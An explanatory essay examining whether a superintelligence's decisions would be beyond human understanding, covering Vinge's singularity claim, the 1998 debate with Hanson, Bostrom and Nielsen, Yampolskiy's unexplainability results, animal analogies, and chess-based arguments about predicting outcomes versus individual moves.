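# Are superintelligent minds' decisions beyond human understanding?

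## What does it mean to say a mind is beyond human understanding?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1990s, some transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, have claimed that such a mind would make decisions no human could understand or judge. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did much to spread the idea with a 1993 essay. Critics reply that the claim fails to distinguish what people cannot understand at all from what they cannot understand quickly enough, and some suspect mysticism. The dispute draws on the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation, and recently on some evidence, because machines now outperform people at many specific tasks.

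A fair part of the disagreement comes from the wording. "Beyond human understanding" may mean that nobody could predict what the mind will do next, or that nobody could follow its reasons even after hearing them. Either claim may be about one person working unaided or about all scientists working together with computers. People can easily mistake good evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another.

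### Superintelligence and its forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in almost every field, social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it has conscious experience. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on the safety of advanced AI, gives a slightly stricter definition, under which a superintelligence outperforms any and all humans on every cognitive problem.

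Both definitions describe performance without mentioning comprehension, and how well a system performs does not determine whether people can understand it. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet the engineers who build it understand how it works. Conversely, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program less competent than a human may still surprise its makers because it searches among options that people have trouble exploring. Concluding that we cannot understand a system because it outperforms us therefore requires a further premise, which neither definition supplies.

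The belief that a superintelligent mind must be beyond human understanding may rest on an unnoticed assumption that intelligence is a single scale. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence. One is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and another is a measurable quantity along a single dimension. It seems natural that humans couldn't understand a mind far enough along that dimension. But if intelligence is a bundle of abilities, this doesn't follow until someone specifies which ability humans lack that they would need to understand such a mind.

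The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves by gaining members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do.

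These forms would give an onlooker different kinds of trouble. Suppose a mind works like a human one but ten thousand times faster. One minute of its deliberation then contains about a week of human thinking, with no breaks for sleep; at a million times human speed the minute contains nearly two years. Every step is of a kind a person could follow, and the person is hopelessly late. With a collective the difficulty is volume. Each member's contribution may be quite ordinary while nobody has read all of them, a situation familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation. (Bostrom's 1998 paper refused to call companies or the scientific community superintelligences, since there are many things they do worse than one brain: you cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

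Only the quality form suggests thoughts that people could not understand however long they had. Even there, the guide describes what humans cannot *do* in practice, and doing something is usually harder than understanding it. Most people who can follow a proof, for example, could never have found it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will be incomprehensible. He grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks both may require more than the smartest human has.

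### Predicting, explaining, checking, evaluating

A decision process is the steps by which a mind gets from its information and goals to an action. Arbital describes the standard case as a loop in which the agent observes, learns, models the consequences of its possible actions, acts, and observes the results. To achieve an outcome Z, the agent may reason backwards, finding that Y would bring about Z and X would bring about Y, until it reaches something it can do now. Arbital also allows for powerful programs that don't work by this loop, so a decision process doesn't have to follow it.

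An observer can lack one kind of knowledge about a mind and still have others. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not intuit its exact moves in advance. But they knew how it chose among moves, and, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* stresses, they knew it would try to win.

Yampolskiy describes a hypothetical superintelligent chess program that sacrifices its queen, the strongest piece on the board. When someone asks why, the program shows that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. We can imagine a decent club player watching.

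The club player almost certainly could not *predict the action*, since giving away the queen would be near the bottom of her list, but she could easily *predict the outcome*, a win for the program. Being unsure of the move but confident of the result is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when they know its final goals. That claim is about actions, so it is compatible with the club player's confidence about the result.

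To *explain* a decision is to give the reasons for it afterwards. The club player can do this only after the program shows its line of play, and she could then repeat the explanation to a friend.

To *check* is to confirm that a claim behind the decision is true, here the claim that mate in twelve is forced. If White made the sacrifice, the checker needs to consider only the program's recommended move on each White turn, but every legal reply on each Black turn, since Black may try any of them. White plays twelve moves and Black eleven. If Black never has more than one legal reply, there is a single line to read. If Black always has two, there are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, which a person could read in a weekend. With three replies each time there are 177,147 lines, and with thirty there are more than 10 quadrillion. These are upper limits, because many replies lose sooner and many lines reach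 the same positions, but a proof can still be simple at every step and too long for anyone to read through. A computer can read it instead, if the checker is willing to trust the computer.

To *evaluate* a decision is to judge whether it was good. In chess, this looks the same as checking, because everyone agrees beforehand that winning is what counts. But in a casual game against a discouraged seven-year-old, a move that correctly forces mate may well be a bad one. Outside games, people seldom agree on a standard, so someone might confirm every factual claim behind a decision and still not know whether to welcome it.

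A person can also predict a decision without understanding it. Anyone with a copy of a chess program and its settings can run it on the same position and, randomness aside, learn exactly what it will play, but may have no explanation for the move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly says only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

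"Explain" is also ambiguous, and Yampolskiy uses it in two senses without quite pointing out the difference. In the chess example, the explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. In another example, a neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting a great many numerical weights, approves or refuses a loan based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Here the explanation is an account of how the network reached its answer. If the account includes only the two most important facts, it omits ninety-eight others that contributed; if it lists all hundred with their weights, nobody learns anything. That seems right as far as it goes. But the club player also has no idea how the chess program came to consider the queen sacrifice among all the moves it might have examined, and she doesn't need to know that to see that the sacrifice wins. Having good reasons for a decision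 is separate from being able to follow the process that produced it, so a mind's process could be opaque even if its decisions could be fully justified.

### How strong is the claim, and who is the human?

People who say that no human could understand a decision may have any of the following in mind.

The strongest claim is that the decision is *incomprehensible in principle*, meaning that no human could understand it even with unlimited time, notes and patient teaching. A much weaker claim is that it is *incomprehensible in real time*, meaning that people could understand it, but not before it has taken effect. A third claim, also weaker than the first but in a different way, is that no *single* human could understand it, though a group with tools might.

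When people don't understand a decision, they can't easily tell whether teaching would help. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but they could stare at a sketch of an air conditioner and still not recognise it as a solution. A LessWrong entry on *strong uncontainability*, which tells nearly the same story about the tenth century, adds that they would not expect the design to work *until someone told them* how pressure relates to temperature. The machine might seem to them beyond human understanding, although a few physics lessons would explain it. A decision would be incomprehensible in principle only if such lessons would always fail, for every pupil, because of how human minds work. Humans can already carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough paper, so whether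 such a decision could exist is a question about what computer scientists call computational universality.

People already rely on many things that "no single human" understands. Bostrom mentioned in 1998 that producing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. Presumably none of them understood the whole design, yet nobody concluded that chips were beyond human understanding. Each engineer could explain one part and how it connected to the parts around it. This works when a problem can be divided into parts, which is also where collective intelligence does best, according to the reading-group guide. If a decision's reasons all depended on one another, so that none made sense alone, a group would find it much harder to understand than a chip.

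Whether a mind is beyond understanding depends on whose understanding is meant. Yampolskiy observes that an explanation's usefulness depends on who is trying to follow it. An explanation that defeats a novice may be routine to a specialist. Humanity with its instruments can do more still, although instruments help with some tasks more than others. A computer that reads through 177,147 lines of chess helps people check that a mate works, but it doesn't help them understand why unless it also finds a pattern in those lines that a person can grasp. A machine's help seems to count fully toward people's ability to predict and check decisions, but it counts toward their ability to explain them only if someone ends up able to give the reasons.

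The strong claim is that a superintelligence would make some decisions whose reasons humans could never understand and whose merits they could never judge, even if they worked together with any instruments and any amount of time and teaching. The weak claim is that an unaided person often could not predict what a superintelligence would do, or work through its reasons before the decision took effect. Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, which is already true of club chess players and chess engines. Many positions lie between the two. For example, one could hold that people would eventually be able to explain every decision, but always too late to stop a bad one, which would still be alarming in practice.

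Even the strong claim covers only some decisions. Arbital notes that no machine can do better than draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who has learned the basic strategies, because people can play the game perfectly. Yampolskiy also sets such cases aside.

His own definitions are among the few attempts to state the strong claim exactly. He calls an AI *unexplainable* if, for certain of its decisions, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and *incomprehensible* if, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The words "no human" make this a strong claim. But the definitions also depend heavily on "completely" and "100%", which set a standard that people rarely meet with one another. Most of us, as he says, cannot explain how we recognise a face. At one point he also moves from the strong claim to the weak one. He proposes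 a barrier at concepts that would take an IQ above 250, because no person has ever tested so high, then adds that in practice the barrier may be much lower, since the average IQ is 100 and memory and attention are limited. The average person's limits are relevant to the weak claim, but they are little evidence of what the ablest people could understand if they worked together for a few decades with access to a library.

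On whether the strong claim has been proven, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviews several dozen results of this general kind and marks which have proofs. It lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven, though not rigorously, and questions how "superhuman" should be defined. It lists Yampolskiy's unexplainability and incomprehensibility results as not proven, and notes that both rest on treating an explanation as a proof. Another incomprehensibility result in the same table is listed as proven, but it uses "comprehension" in a narrow technical sense that includes producing a proof. The club player had to do much less than that to see why the queen was given up.

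## Where did the claim come from, and do the animal comparisons support it?

Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt in print at what he called the Singularity. He gave a fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks that "wake up" together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the human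 brain.

### The wall, and the reasons for it

Vinge's phrase "opaque wall across the future" comes from a passage about his own trade, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail what technology may do. He reported that more and more of them felt such a wall. They could once set the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even a story about an empire within the solar system seemed to fall beyond the wall. The phrase originally described what novelists find hard to imagine, which is different from what people couldn't understand even if someone explained it to them.

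One of Vinge's reasons was speed. Natural selection tests solutions by whether animals live or die. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge concluded that the result would differ from our past as radically as we differ from the lower animals. But this is an argument that change will come quickly, and a historian with enough time might still understand all of it.

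Vinge called superintelligence that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and thought that most speculation never got beyond it. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. To convey the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. This is his only reason that bears on what people could understand with unlimited time. If extra time never lets a dog think a human thought, it might never let a human think a strongly superhuman one.

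Towards the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge describes what superintelligent minds would be like. They would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought our usual ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate and fairly stable, so they would not fit the new era, though some notions of ethics would still apply. This seems to make such minds' decisions hard to evaluate rather than hard to understand. Suppose a mind splits in two, one half makes a promise, and the halves merge again. We may be unsure whether the merged mind must keep the promise, but we have no trouble understanding the case.

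Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He was blunter in interviews. Wired's *Singular Visionary* quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He also liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, you could explain everything to him and he would understand it in a day or two, but you could not explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had surprising consequences that people could understand once they had happened. Vinge suggested that after superhuman intelligence we would be like the goldfish, which is a stronger claim because it means we could not understand events even if someone explained them to us.

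### What the critics of 1998 pulled apart

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea so that it would be examined closely, as he relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed for two weeks that September on the Extropians email list, where transhumanists met. Vinge remarked in his replies that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. These commentators mostly accepted that such a machine could be built, but objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

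Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence dates from the same year, complained that people used "singularity" for at least three separate things, which he called Verticality (extremely rapid technological change), Superintelligence, and Unpredictability. These need not occur together. If change were very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal about the world afterwards, Bostrom thought any argument about whether to call this a singularity would be purely verbal.

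He considered Unpredictability a very strong claim, since it says not only that we know little about the world after superintelligence but that such knowledge cannot be had. Anyone who really believed this, he pointed out, would have no reason to work for a good outcome, because nothing they did now would have foreseeable effects then. This doesn't show that the claim is false, since the truth may be discouraging. It does suggest that few people believe it without reservation. Vinge's own paper urged readers to look for starting conditions that would make the change less harmful, which makes little sense if nothing on the other side can be known. (Bostrom went on to offer some predictions of his own about posthumans, based mainly on their goals.)

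The physicist Michael Nielsen also found three claims in Vinge, but cut them differently:

- *Dominant AI*: within a few decades, AI will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- *Incomprehensibility*: if that happens, we cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- *Defeatism*: new technology will make possible whatever the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

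Nielsen doubted that AI would become dominant, because very intelligent machines might want something quite different from what humans want, much as humans and bacteria can each be said to dominate the Earth. He argued against Incomprehensibility on the grounds that we can predict something, at least to a degree, whenever we have reason to give the possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but it would have been silly to give them equal odds. By this standard, ruling out a possibility counts as a prediction, and physics rules out many. For example, special relativity gives us strong reason to think that no AI will ever send a signal faster than light.

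Nielsen's answer to Defeatism was that we don't yet know what the laws of physics allow. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Further limits may follow from what we already know. Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhumans could not attain.

This refutes the claim that we can predict nothing, but it helps only a little in predicting decisions. We can use the laws of physics to rule out some options, but a decision is a choice among the options that remain. Similarly, knowing that bishops move diagonally helps only a little in predicting a grandmaster's next move. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions. Despite its name, his Incomprehensibility hypothesis is entirely about prediction, because he took Vinge's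 "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He noted that we can understand things without being able to predict them. So someone could accept everything he wrote and still think that a superintelligence's reasons would make no sense to us.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, proposed replacing the Singularity with a "Concept Horizon". He preferred the term because a horizon belongs to an observer, people can reach it from many directions, and it moves as they do. He thought most people had already reached it, because the mix of people and machines around them was too complicated for them to follow. From then on, it would stay about as confusing but change faster. He allowed that large research groups might meanwhile have better and better models of the whole.

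Damien Sullivan made a related point in a post to the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He had heard that the Boeing 747 is another thing that no single person fully understands, and he added that a chief executive's decisions depend on more thinking than any one person could do. On that view, language, money, writing and law had already brought about something like the Singularity.

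The strong claim holds only if some obstacle to understanding is the same for everyone and stays in place however much they learn. Most examples of things "beyond understanding", including the jumbo jet, involve limits that vary from person to person and recede as people learn more.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result if technical progress continued for some years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it very credible. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version,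 but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

The new wording is much weaker. "Unknowable" is absolute, while "less understandable" is a comparison that would be true even if people could understand everything after long enough study. If Mark Twain had needed ten years to catch up instead of two days, our world would already be less understandable to him than Vinge supposed. The subject has also changed, from everything beyond a certain point to forms of progress, and applying the claim to a particular mind's decisions would take a further argument. Vinge also explained that he took the word "singularity" from mathematical modelling, where it suggested to him a place at which a simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, so the term doesn't imply that what lies beyond that place is impossible to describe.

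Vinge kept the word "qualitatively", which implies that the new kind of progress would not just be harder to understand in the way that a long manual is harder than a short one. But he did not say how we would recognise a qualitative difference, and until someone does, it's difficult to know what would count against the claim.

One idea that had softened his view concerns decisions directly. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. Most of what happens in our own minds happens without our awareness, and the superhuman might similarly have extraordinarily good intuition, with a vast number of simpler processes doing the work and a top level choosing based on their results. If the top level learned that a bridge would fail on Thursday and closed it on Wednesday, anyone could understand that decision, though perhaps nobody could understand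 how the lower levels had predicted the failure. On this picture, people might easily understand why a superhuman acted on its beliefs, even if they couldn't understand how it formed them.

In *Singularity*, a message to the list dated 7 September, Hanson (1998) took the restatement as a concession. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that higher technologies might make possible styles of thinking radically different from ours. He now questioned the timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that our descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted to see the argument for that.

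Hanson didn't get much of an answer. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) repeated the two points and added that they did not restrict what the posthuman world would be like. Asked to bet, Vinge ranked a very sudden transition first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle," and said that, as far as he could tell, Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This is slightly unfair, since "less understandable" is a claim about human knowledge, but it is so weak that almost any future in which superhumans arrive would confirm it.

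Vinge kept using the stronger language elsewhere. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke after he had retired from teaching, he described the world after the Singularity as "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In a 2008 interview published by David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was more inclined than most people to think we cannot see beyond it. He also repeated the goldfish comparison, saying a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Perhaps he believed the strong claim intuitively but defended the mild one in argument.

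### Does the goldfish argument work?

The intuition rests mostly on the comparison with animals, so it is worth setting out what someone has to accept to get from goldfish to the strong claim:

1. Goldfish cannot understand human decisions, however long they have and however patiently we teach them.
2. This is because humans are far more intelligent than goldfish.
3. In general, no mind can understand the decisions of a mind that exceeds it by so large a gap.
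4. A superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as large a gap.
5. So humans could not understand a superintelligence's decisions, however long they had and however patiently it taught them.

The conclusion does follow from lines 3 and 4, and the facts about goldfish are there to make line 3 believable.

Animals can predict some of what people do even if they don't understand us. Hal Finney, writing on the Extropians list, considered the harder case of insects, which probably don't understand anything in our sense of the word but predict us rather well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape the people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around us for a very long time. A goldfish that swims to the surface when its owner approaches with food has also correctly predicted a human decision. Finney concluded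 that we might likewise predict some of what posthumans do while their mental life remained far beyond us.

This does not refute the strong claim, since neither the cockroach nor the goldfish understands our reasons. But the comparison, taken at face value, supports only incomprehension, not total unpredictability. Bostrom allowed that we might also be unable to imagine what a posthuman's experiences feel like, just as a goldfish cannot imagine ours. He added that this need not stop us from predicting much of what posthumans do or from following their reasons. For example, a person who has never tasted coffee can understand why somebody else makes some.

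Hanson disputed the step from the goldfish's failure to a general rule. He questioned whether comprehension follows a single ranking of creatures, in which each can understand nothing of those well above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. In his view, how well one mind can understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Humans can think abstractly and have whole sciences devoted to minds. He saw little reason to doubt that a concept of mind we had not yet developed could be explained to us.

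Both explanations fit the goldfish equally well, because it is far less intelligent than we are and also can't think abstractly, but they have different implications for humans. If the goldfish fails because of the size of the gap, a large enough gap would also keep humans from understanding a superintelligence. If it fails because it can't think abstractly, humans don't share that limitation, and a superintelligence would need some further ability that we lack entirely, rather than just being better at what we already do, to be beyond our understanding. Hanson's explanation, the missing ability, has the advantage of giving a reason for the goldfish's failure, while "It is too far below us" mostly restates the fact that needs explaining.

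The claim that a superintelligence would be *as far* above us as we are above goldfish assumes a single scale of intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption, which they call the linear model, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well with some and badly with others. To give it an overall score, you would have to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. They argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary, because different weights would be about as plausible and give a very different score.

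An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison depends on the weight given to each ability. Suppose we score minds on calculating speed and abstract reasoning. The goldfish gets 1 and 0, the human 2 and 10, and the machine 1,000 and 12. If both abilities count equally, the averages are 0.5, 6 and 506, and the machine is about 91 times as far above the human as the human is above the goldfish. If calculating speed gets only a thousandth of the total weight, the same minds score roughly 0, 10 and 13, and the machine's lead over the human is less than a third of the human's lead over the goldfish.

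The machine ranks above the human both times because it beats the human at both tasks. A superintelligence by definition outdoes humans at nearly everything, so almost any sensible weighting will put it above us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument challenges only the size of the gap. It shows that "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights, and that a person who wants a frightening answer can choose weights that produce one.

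They also doubt that a superintelligence in this sense is the most likely outcome. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they expect systems that far surpass us at some things and fall short at others, and they think we will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from us. Keeping a few advantages is not much comfort, though, since even goldfish are better than we are at some things, such as living in ponds.

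### The best reply for the comparison

Someone who believes the strong claim can give up the ladder comparison and still use the goldfish. A goldfish lacks abstract thought and has no way of noticing that it does. If there were a further ability that stood to abstract thought as abstract thought stands to whatever goldfish do, we wouldn't notice its absence either, and the world would look to us just as it does now. Vinge's sped-up dog was meant to make this point. Someone who argues this way can agree with Hanson that animals fail because they lack an ability, and ask how he knows that abstract thought was the last one to gain.

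Chimpanzees are a harder case for this version than goldfish are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that apes presumably have general intelligence. If so, a mind can be fairly general, cope with a wide range of situations, and still be unable to follow a discussion of mortgage rates. Hanson could answer that apes lack a general language, which he thought was arguably the most important recent step in evolution. He also held that, according to our best theories of language, logic and computation, there is a sharp line between general systems and restricted ones, with humans on the general side. Facts about chimpanzees can't settle whether such a line exists, or whether being on the general side is enough to understand everything, so those questions have to be settled by examining the theories.

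A contributor to *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 thread on the Extropians list, preferred to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" using concepts we already have from studying humans, animals and computers. This work would be futile if we could never grasp the most important ideas about minds. The contributor mentioned a complaint among older researchers that each new generation reinvents the same ideas under new names, and noted that on the incomprehensibility view this would happen because minds like ours cannot grasp the ideas that matter. That does sound far-fetched. But the complaint would be just as natural if researchers had already found most of the important ideas as it would if they kept reaching the limits of what they could think, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

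The animal comparisons show that a mind can lack a major ability without knowing it. An ability beyond ours is therefore conceivable, and the fact that new abilities have appeared before may be slight evidence that another could. But this gives no reason to think that any particular superintelligence would have such an ability or use it in its decisions. It might outperform humans at everything we care about without one.

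Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own view offers a different defence of the claim, which doesn't depend on AI being more intelligent than us. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", because it has a different architecture and origin, and goals that its makers impose on it. They suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we may fail to appreciate what it is up to, and they mention octopuses, whose lives differ so much from ours that we have trouble understanding even their goals. An AI may well puzzle us more than an equally capable human would. But few people think octopuses are cleverer than we are. If strangeness is what makes minds hard to understand, a stupid machine could be as baffling as a brilliant one, and a superintelligence that thought in fairly human ways might be easier to follow than either.

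People can also sometimes explain strange behavior by investigating it. Researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a picture by changing it in ways that no human eye would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded from experiments that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Many critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing, but researchers found a reason for them by testing the programs, even though people still could not see the features.

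## Are smarter minds unpredictable?

Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and he once tried to sell a similar story. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that Arbital quotes: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The rule behind this, which Arbital calls Vinge's Law, is that nobody can say exactly what someone smarter would do, because anyone who could would already be that smart. Novelists can partly get around the rule because they can spend a month on a deduction their detective makes in a second, and they choose the murderer before inventing the clues. People dealing with a real mind smarter than their own have neither advantage.

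### The chess argument

If you could predict every move that the chess computer Deep Blue would make in any position, you could play as well as it does by making the move it would make in your place. But you can't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't predict every move it would make.

This argument seems sound for chess, but it relies on features of chess that many activities lack. Copying a chess move takes no skill, while correctly predicting where a surgeon will cut doesn't enable someone to perform the operation. Chess players also start with the same pieces, whereas a person might correctly predict that a billionaire will buy a certain company but lack the money to buy it herself. In these cases, even perfect prediction wouldn't make the predictor a match for the other party, so being outmatched doesn't show that she can't predict them. A defender of the argument can reply that only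 the quality of the choices matters, not the ability to carry them out. That seems right, but it limits the argument to judgment and leaves out the other sources of an agent's power.

The argument also shows only that a weaker player can't predict *every* move a stronger one makes. If a champion can safely recapture a queen, a beginner will expect her to do it. Suppose the beginner has a 95% chance of predicting each of the champion's moves, and the champion makes forty in a game. If the predictions are independent, the chance of getting all forty right is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. A beginner who played by these predictions would go wrong about twice a game, and against a strong opponent one bad mistake is often enough to lose. So someone could predict most of what a smarter player does and still play far worse.

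### Confidence in the result

Suppose you are watching two strangers play, one rated 800 Elo points above the other. (Elo ratings are calculated from players' past results.) You see five reasonable moves for the stronger player and have no idea which she prefers, so you give each a 20% chance. If she faces forty choices like this, your chance of predicting every move is 0.2<sup>40</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>.

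The Elo system also gives her expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

Here D is her rating advantage. With D = 800, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. She will win at least 98% of such games, because even if she never lost, only 2% could be draws. The formula gives 0.5 for equal players, 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.91 for a gap of 400. A wider gap therefore makes the result easier to predict, but it generally doesn't help a weak onlooker guess the moves. The club player watching the queen sacrifice is in this position, which is called Vingean uncertainty.

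You can know a lot about how a game will end while knowing little about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the odds you would give for Deep Blue's move in the same position. In any given position, your predictions for the next move are the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

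To see why, suppose that two of your five candidate moves are always sound, the other three always lose, and you can't tell which are which. Deep Blue can identify the sound moves, so it plays one every time. RandomBlue has only a 0.4<sup>10</sup> chance, about 1 in 10,000, of playing sound moves ten times in a row. The rules of chess determine which moves are sound, and with unlimited computing power you could work that out yourself. Without it, your belief that Deep Blue will win reflects its ability to identify sound moves better than you can, which your odds for its next move leave out.

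For the same reason, you should react differently to a surprising move from Deep Blue than to one from RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized, and your prospects are worse. The same move from RandomBlue should cheer you up. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about the chess program Stockfish 17. When a better player surprises you, there is something about the game you didn't know.

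A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, remarked that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and that you can be confident of beating them. So surprising moves alone don't show that a player is smart, and you need to know something about the player already to tell.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes what you need to know to predict an outcome without predicting each step. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he has never visited. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently, and knows the roads, but he doesn't have to know where in the city they started.

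Some readers doubted that this had much to do with intelligence. A pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, observed that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but everyone expects about half of many tosses to be heads. In 1,000 tosses, the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time.

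However, you can work out the total for the coins from the odds for each toss, whereas the odds for each turn would mislead you about the driver. If you gave left, right and straight ahead a one-in-three chance each at every junction and knew nothing else, you would expect the car to wander around the city. Another reader had drawn the same distinction between pinball machines and Kasparov, arguing that you need to know Kasparov is trying to win to predict that he will.

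The best explanation in the discussion compares the driver to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the heating adjusts to the weather. The result is predictable because the system chooses its actions to produce it. The comparison also makes Vingean uncertainty seem less strange, since we are in much the same position with a thermostat, which people don't find mysterious.

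### Small domains and unlisted options

The chess argument assumes that you can't play as well as the smarter agent. A careful ten-year-old can play tic-tac-toe as well as a superintelligence, so the argument gives no reason to think she couldn't predict its moves in that game. Arbital therefore limits its principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

Even in tic-tac-toe, the child may fail to predict a perfect player's opening move, because all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides play well and the player has no reason to prefer one. But she can list all nine and learn a good reply to each. For most practical purposes, being prepared for an action matters more than predicting exactly which one will be taken.

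Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't imagine all the strategies it might use. A chess novice playing a strong program can list its legal moves but not the plans behind them, so Arbital regards the program as uncontainable for her on the board. It is easily containable in the wider world, because she knows it won't reach out and upset the pieces. The worrying case is an agent that is uncontainable in the real world, where nobody can list all the actions it could take.

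The difference affects how badly a forecast can go wrong. A common measure of surprise is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability you gave to what actually happened. A move that you rated at 20% gives you 2.3 bits of surprise, and one that you rated at one in a million gives you about 20. If you never thought of an option and so gave it no probability, the surprise is infinite. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* predicted that this would happen to us with advanced AI. You can avoid infinite surprise by reserving, say, 5% for "something else", but that doesn't tell you what to prepare for.

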